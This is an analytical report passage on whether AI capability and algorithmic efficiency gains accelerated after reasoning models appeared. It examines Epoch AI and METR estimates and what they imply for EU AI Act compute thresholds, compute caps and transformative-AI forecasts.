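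The acceleration is fairly well supported, but its size and date are much less certain. The 90% interval for the ratio is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve, so a gradual acceleration over several years could also explain the data. The result is also not independent of the earlier one, because the index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and largely the same scores.

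The date also depends on the shape of the fitted line. In an analysis of data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, and reasoning models by 14 points a year from September 2024. The two lines are about 4.7 points apart on the day OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so the change began with a jump worth roughly nine months of progress at the old pace. If extended backwards, the lines would meet in early February 2024. A fitted line that cannot jump has to bend somewhere near that point, which would explain why both earlier analyses date the change to months before the first reasoning models. The April 2024 break is therefore not good evidence that anything important happened that month.

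Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It fits eight kinds of curve to the data up to successive dates and compares how well they predict later models, mainly those of the following six months. Three of the four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. A pair of lines again predicted these three best, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

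The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change of pace reliably. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and training by trial and error works well, so the acceleration may be weaker in other areas. The report came out in April 2026, about 19 months after the first reasoning models.

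### Three windows, three answers

The choice of window strongly affects the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizons. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and calculated the doubling time over three windows. The last column of the table converts the new figures into yearly growth.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
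|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

The new figure for the full series uses old estimates for the three earliest models because METR did not retest them. All three doubling times are valid averages over different windows, centred on about mid-2022 for the longest, mid-2024 for the middle one and late 2024 for the shortest. They differ because growth was faster later on, and which one is useful depends on the question.

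Whether the middle window shows a speed-up depends on the tasks. On the old tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 129 to 211 days, which contains the long-run figure of 196, so the data were consistent with no change. On the new tasks, the interval ends at 161 days, below the long-run figure. The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, so the line through the recent models became steeper. METR thinks the two sets of tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty and so measure slightly different trends. The doubling time for the full series hardly changed, so in this case a longer window was less sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's correction of March 2026 should lengthen the doubling times for the later windows.

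METR gives no interval for the shortest window, which has the fewest models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which first published METR's time horizons, found in one check without the shortest tasks that growth in 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the original report also noted a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. The essay treats METR's January 2026 update as confirmation of the speed-up. About ten months passed between the two reports, although METR was already tracking the trend.

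Access to unreleased models could shorten the wait. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. This estimate was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders cannot check such data, and according to the summary, METR said that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

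### From capability to efficiency

All these series measure capability, so a faster rise could come from larger training runs, more compute at the time of use or better algorithms. The three increased together in late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out.

Converting capability gains into efficiency gains also magnifies any change in pace. At the central values in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, growing compute adds about 0.25 units of capability a year. If that contribution stayed constant, algorithms and data added 0.10 units a year before the break and 0.44 after it, equivalent to efficiency gains of about 1.8-fold and 13-fold a year. Under that assumption, a doubling in the pace of capability gains becomes a more than fourfold rise in the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress.

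METR's doubling times give an even wider range. The three windows in the table imply efficiency gains of about 4-fold, 18-fold and 140-fold a year under Whitfill and colleagues' method, with their slope and compute growth. The last figure is hard to believe. Probably either some of the recent growth in time horizons came from things the method doesn't count, such as longer reasoning when the model is used, or the relationship between compute and time horizon has changed.

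A more direct test would follow models trained with the same amount of compute and check whether their capability starts to rise faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* groups its models this way at 19 levels of compute, between about 10^23 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The yearly gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 capability units across the groups, with a median of about 0.4. Each group has only three to ten models, so an earlier and a later half would have at most about five models each, too few to measure the yearly gain in either half.

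## What the lag does to compute thresholds and forecasts

Lawmakers and forecasters need a rate of algorithmic progress long before there is enough data to establish it. A legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP stays fixed, but developers get more capability out of the same compute every year. If a rule is supposed to cover every model as capable as the best ones of 2023, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and someone has to estimate how fast.

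### The European threshold

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", such as evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that a model trained with more than a threshold amount of compute has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official copy of the law as amended up to July 2026. The article requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements as one possible reason, but sets no timetable or rate.

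Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Tracking a fixed capability would mean lowering it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes a different aim, to keep singling out the most advanced models, which would mean raising the threshold because those models use more compute each year. After two and a half years, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would lower the threshold to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while compute growth of 4.5-fold a year would raise it to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

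In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) favour the second aim and recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They think a threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator can examine only a limited number. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering both new evidence on efficiency and the number of models above it.

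This advice assumes that training compute, which Erben and colleagues say grows four- to fivefold a year, grows faster than algorithmic efficiency. That holds if efficiency triples each year, but not if it grows tenfold, which is Anson Ho's current best guess. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency is hard to measure and that faster gains could require a lower threshold.

Even if a compute threshold rises with the largest training runs, the models it covers depend on the rate of efficiency gains. One proposal sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, matching last year's best model takes 1/13.5 of the compute of this year's largest run when efficiency improves threefold a year, and 1/45 when it improves tenfold. The threshold would therefore cover new models that match the best model from up to 11 months ago at the threefold rate,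 but only up to seven months ago at the tenfold rate.

France and Germany have also pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026, a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

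### Two and a half years without an update

If a capability needed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the compute needed two and a half years later is 10^25 / g^2.5 FLOP.

| Yearly gain | Where the rate comes from | Compute needed after 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's 80% interval | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, models from 2012 to 2023 | 6.4 × 10^23 |
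| 10× | Ho's best guess | 3.2 × 10^22 |
| 20× | MIRI's forecast for 2026 | 5.6 × 10^21 |
| 50× | High end of Ho's 80% interval | 5.7 × 10^20 |

The tenfold row is probably the most accurate for this period, since MIRI found a yearly fall of about ninefold at the level GPT-4 had only just passed. The threefold rate, which mostly describes the years around 2018, would put the line 20 times too high.

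If the true rate is tenfold and a regulator assumes threefold, developers can train models with the target capability using between 3.2 × 10^22 and 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP and stay below the threshold. If the regulator assumes 50-fold, the rule covers developers who use between 5.7 × 10^20 and 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, although their models lack the capability it was meant for. The Commission put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at tens of millions of euros. At the same price per operation, a run of 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP would cost between about €30,000 and €300,000, and one of 5.7 × 10^20 FLOP a few thousand euros at most. A threshold based on the 50-fold rate would therefore cover university groups and small companies.

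A lower threshold also covers older models. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla used about 18 times the compute of the tenfold line, but was far less capable than a 2026 model trained with the same compute. Erben and colleagues note that a falling threshold might need an extra condition, such as a development date, to exclude such models.

The choice between a central value and the fast end depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose the harm is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude by which the line is wrong, and a line one order too high does k times as much harm as a line one order too low. The rate that minimizes expected harm then has a probability of k / (1 + k) of exceeding the true rate. If both errors are equally bad, that rate is Ho's central estimate of tenfold. If missing capable models is three times as bad, the rate is about 23-fold, treating his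 interval as lognormal, and the line falls to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. If it is nine times as bad, the rate is the 50-fold upper end.

A regulator could avoid part of the problem by looking for the least compute any known model has used to reach the capability, which is an upper limit on the compute needed. Half a year of new data would seldom reveal a change in the rate of progress, but it might include a model that lowers this limit. Erben and colleagues also ask whether enforcement authorities could pay for ablation experiments, because tests at the scale of the largest models are too expensive for most researchers.

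### A cap that comes down

Under the EU's rule, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk. A cap would forbid training runs above it, so setting it too high or too low would matter more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a cap on the compute anyone may use to train an AI system in a 2023 essay in *Time*. He wanted it backed by international agreements and lowered over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. The essay doesn't specify the starting limit or how quickly it should fall.

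If a compute cap works, it should probably be lowered more slowly than published rates of algorithmic progress imply, because some of that progress came from techniques that save more compute in larger runs, and the cap would stop runs from growing. Lowering the cap to match Forethought's seven-month doubling time for growing compute would reduce it about 20-fold over two and a half years, while matching its 13-month doubling time for fixed compute would reduce it only about fivefold. But the slower rate comes from very small training runs, and developers under a cap could still distil larger models that already exist.

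### Thresholds as a first filter

A common answer to these difficulties is that a compute threshold does not need to be exact. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls for treating the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Evaluations can then identify which models above the line are dangerous. Erben and colleagues argue similarly about the EU, since Article 51 lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute.

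This is a good argument against worrying about a factor of two, but a much weaker one against worrying about a factor of 20, which is the gap between threefold and tenfold annual rates after two and a half years. Evaluations can correct for a threshold that is too low, though this takes extra work, but nobody evaluates a model below the threshold unless the regulator hears about it in some other way. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to such a model, but it has to notice the model first. The Institute for Law & AI itself wants the threshold to come with a way of updating it.

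Outdated efficiency estimates can also weaken checks on the compute that developers report. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, because their developers may have under-reported it. What counts as unusual depends on how fast the regulator thinks efficiency is growing. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and the regulator expected threefold, after two and a half years an honest developer's reported compute would be about a twentieth of what the regulator expected for a model that capable.

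### Old rates in forecasts

Forecasters often build models around a rate of algorithmic progress taken from an earlier study. Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach forecasts when developers will be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model compares the effective compute needed to train such a system with the amount developers can afford each year.

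Epoch AI's model starts from a baseline for algorithmic progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold, which comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study of image classifiers. The model multiplies the 0.4 by an adjustment for other kinds of AI, which Epoch chose in an internal poll. The median adjustment in the appendix is about 0.66, which lowers the rate to about 1.8-fold a year. From 2022 to 2026, that compounds to roughly 11-fold, compared with 81-fold at threefold a year and 10,000-fold at tenfold. The model's median date for transformative AI was 2029, and a faster rate would make it earlier.

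Epoch AI kept a dated list of changes to the model, so its history is easy to follow. The baseline came from an internal poll until July 2023, when Epoch AI replaced the poll with the image study. Epoch AI revised the baseline again that October. The technical appendix still gives a central rate of 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, which matches the abandoned poll. Anyone who rebuilt the model from the appendix would start from about 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Epoch AI switched off the interactive controls in March 2024, so readers who want to try a newer rate have to run the code.

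Ajeya Cotra's bioanchors model originally put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the writer Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress.

Models of a feedback loop in AI research are even more sensitive to the rate. Their results depend on the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Several used Ho and colleagues' threefold rate. Before Ho settled on tenfold, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson pointed out that threefold was too conservative.

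A threefold annual gain is 1.58 doublings, and a tenfold gain is 3.32. If research effort doubled twice a year, r would be 0.79 at the first rate and 1.66 at the second, on opposite sides of the threshold. In the newsletter, Ho expects the higher rate to raise estimates of r several-fold, but on this definition r rises only 2.1-fold if research effort grows at the same rate in both cases.

Updating only the rate would be misleading, because the same models also count gains that may have come from larger training runs as results of research effort. Ho thinks correcting for this makes a runaway feedback loop less likely. After weighing both corrections, he considers such a loop less likely than he did before.

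### What to ask of an estimate

Before using a rate, a regulator or forecaster can ask five questions about it. The table gives the answers for the Direct Approach's baseline and MIRI's forecast.

| Question | Direct Approach baseline | MIRI's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Which models' release dates does the data window cover? | About 2012 to 2022 | March 2023 to September 2025 |
| What is the reference date? | About 2017 | Late 2024 for the data behind it |
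| How wide is the interval, and at what level? | 1.8× to 6× a year (80%) | 2× to 200× a year (80%) |
| What does the rate measure? | Compute needed for a given accuracy on images | Compute needed to reach a score that some model has already reached |
| Which version is it? | October 2023 settings, with older ones in the appendix | December 2025, tied to that month's version of the benchmark index |

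Setting a compute threshold for a fixed capability requires a catch-up rate of algorithmic progress, while forecasting the most capable models requires the rate of frontier progress.
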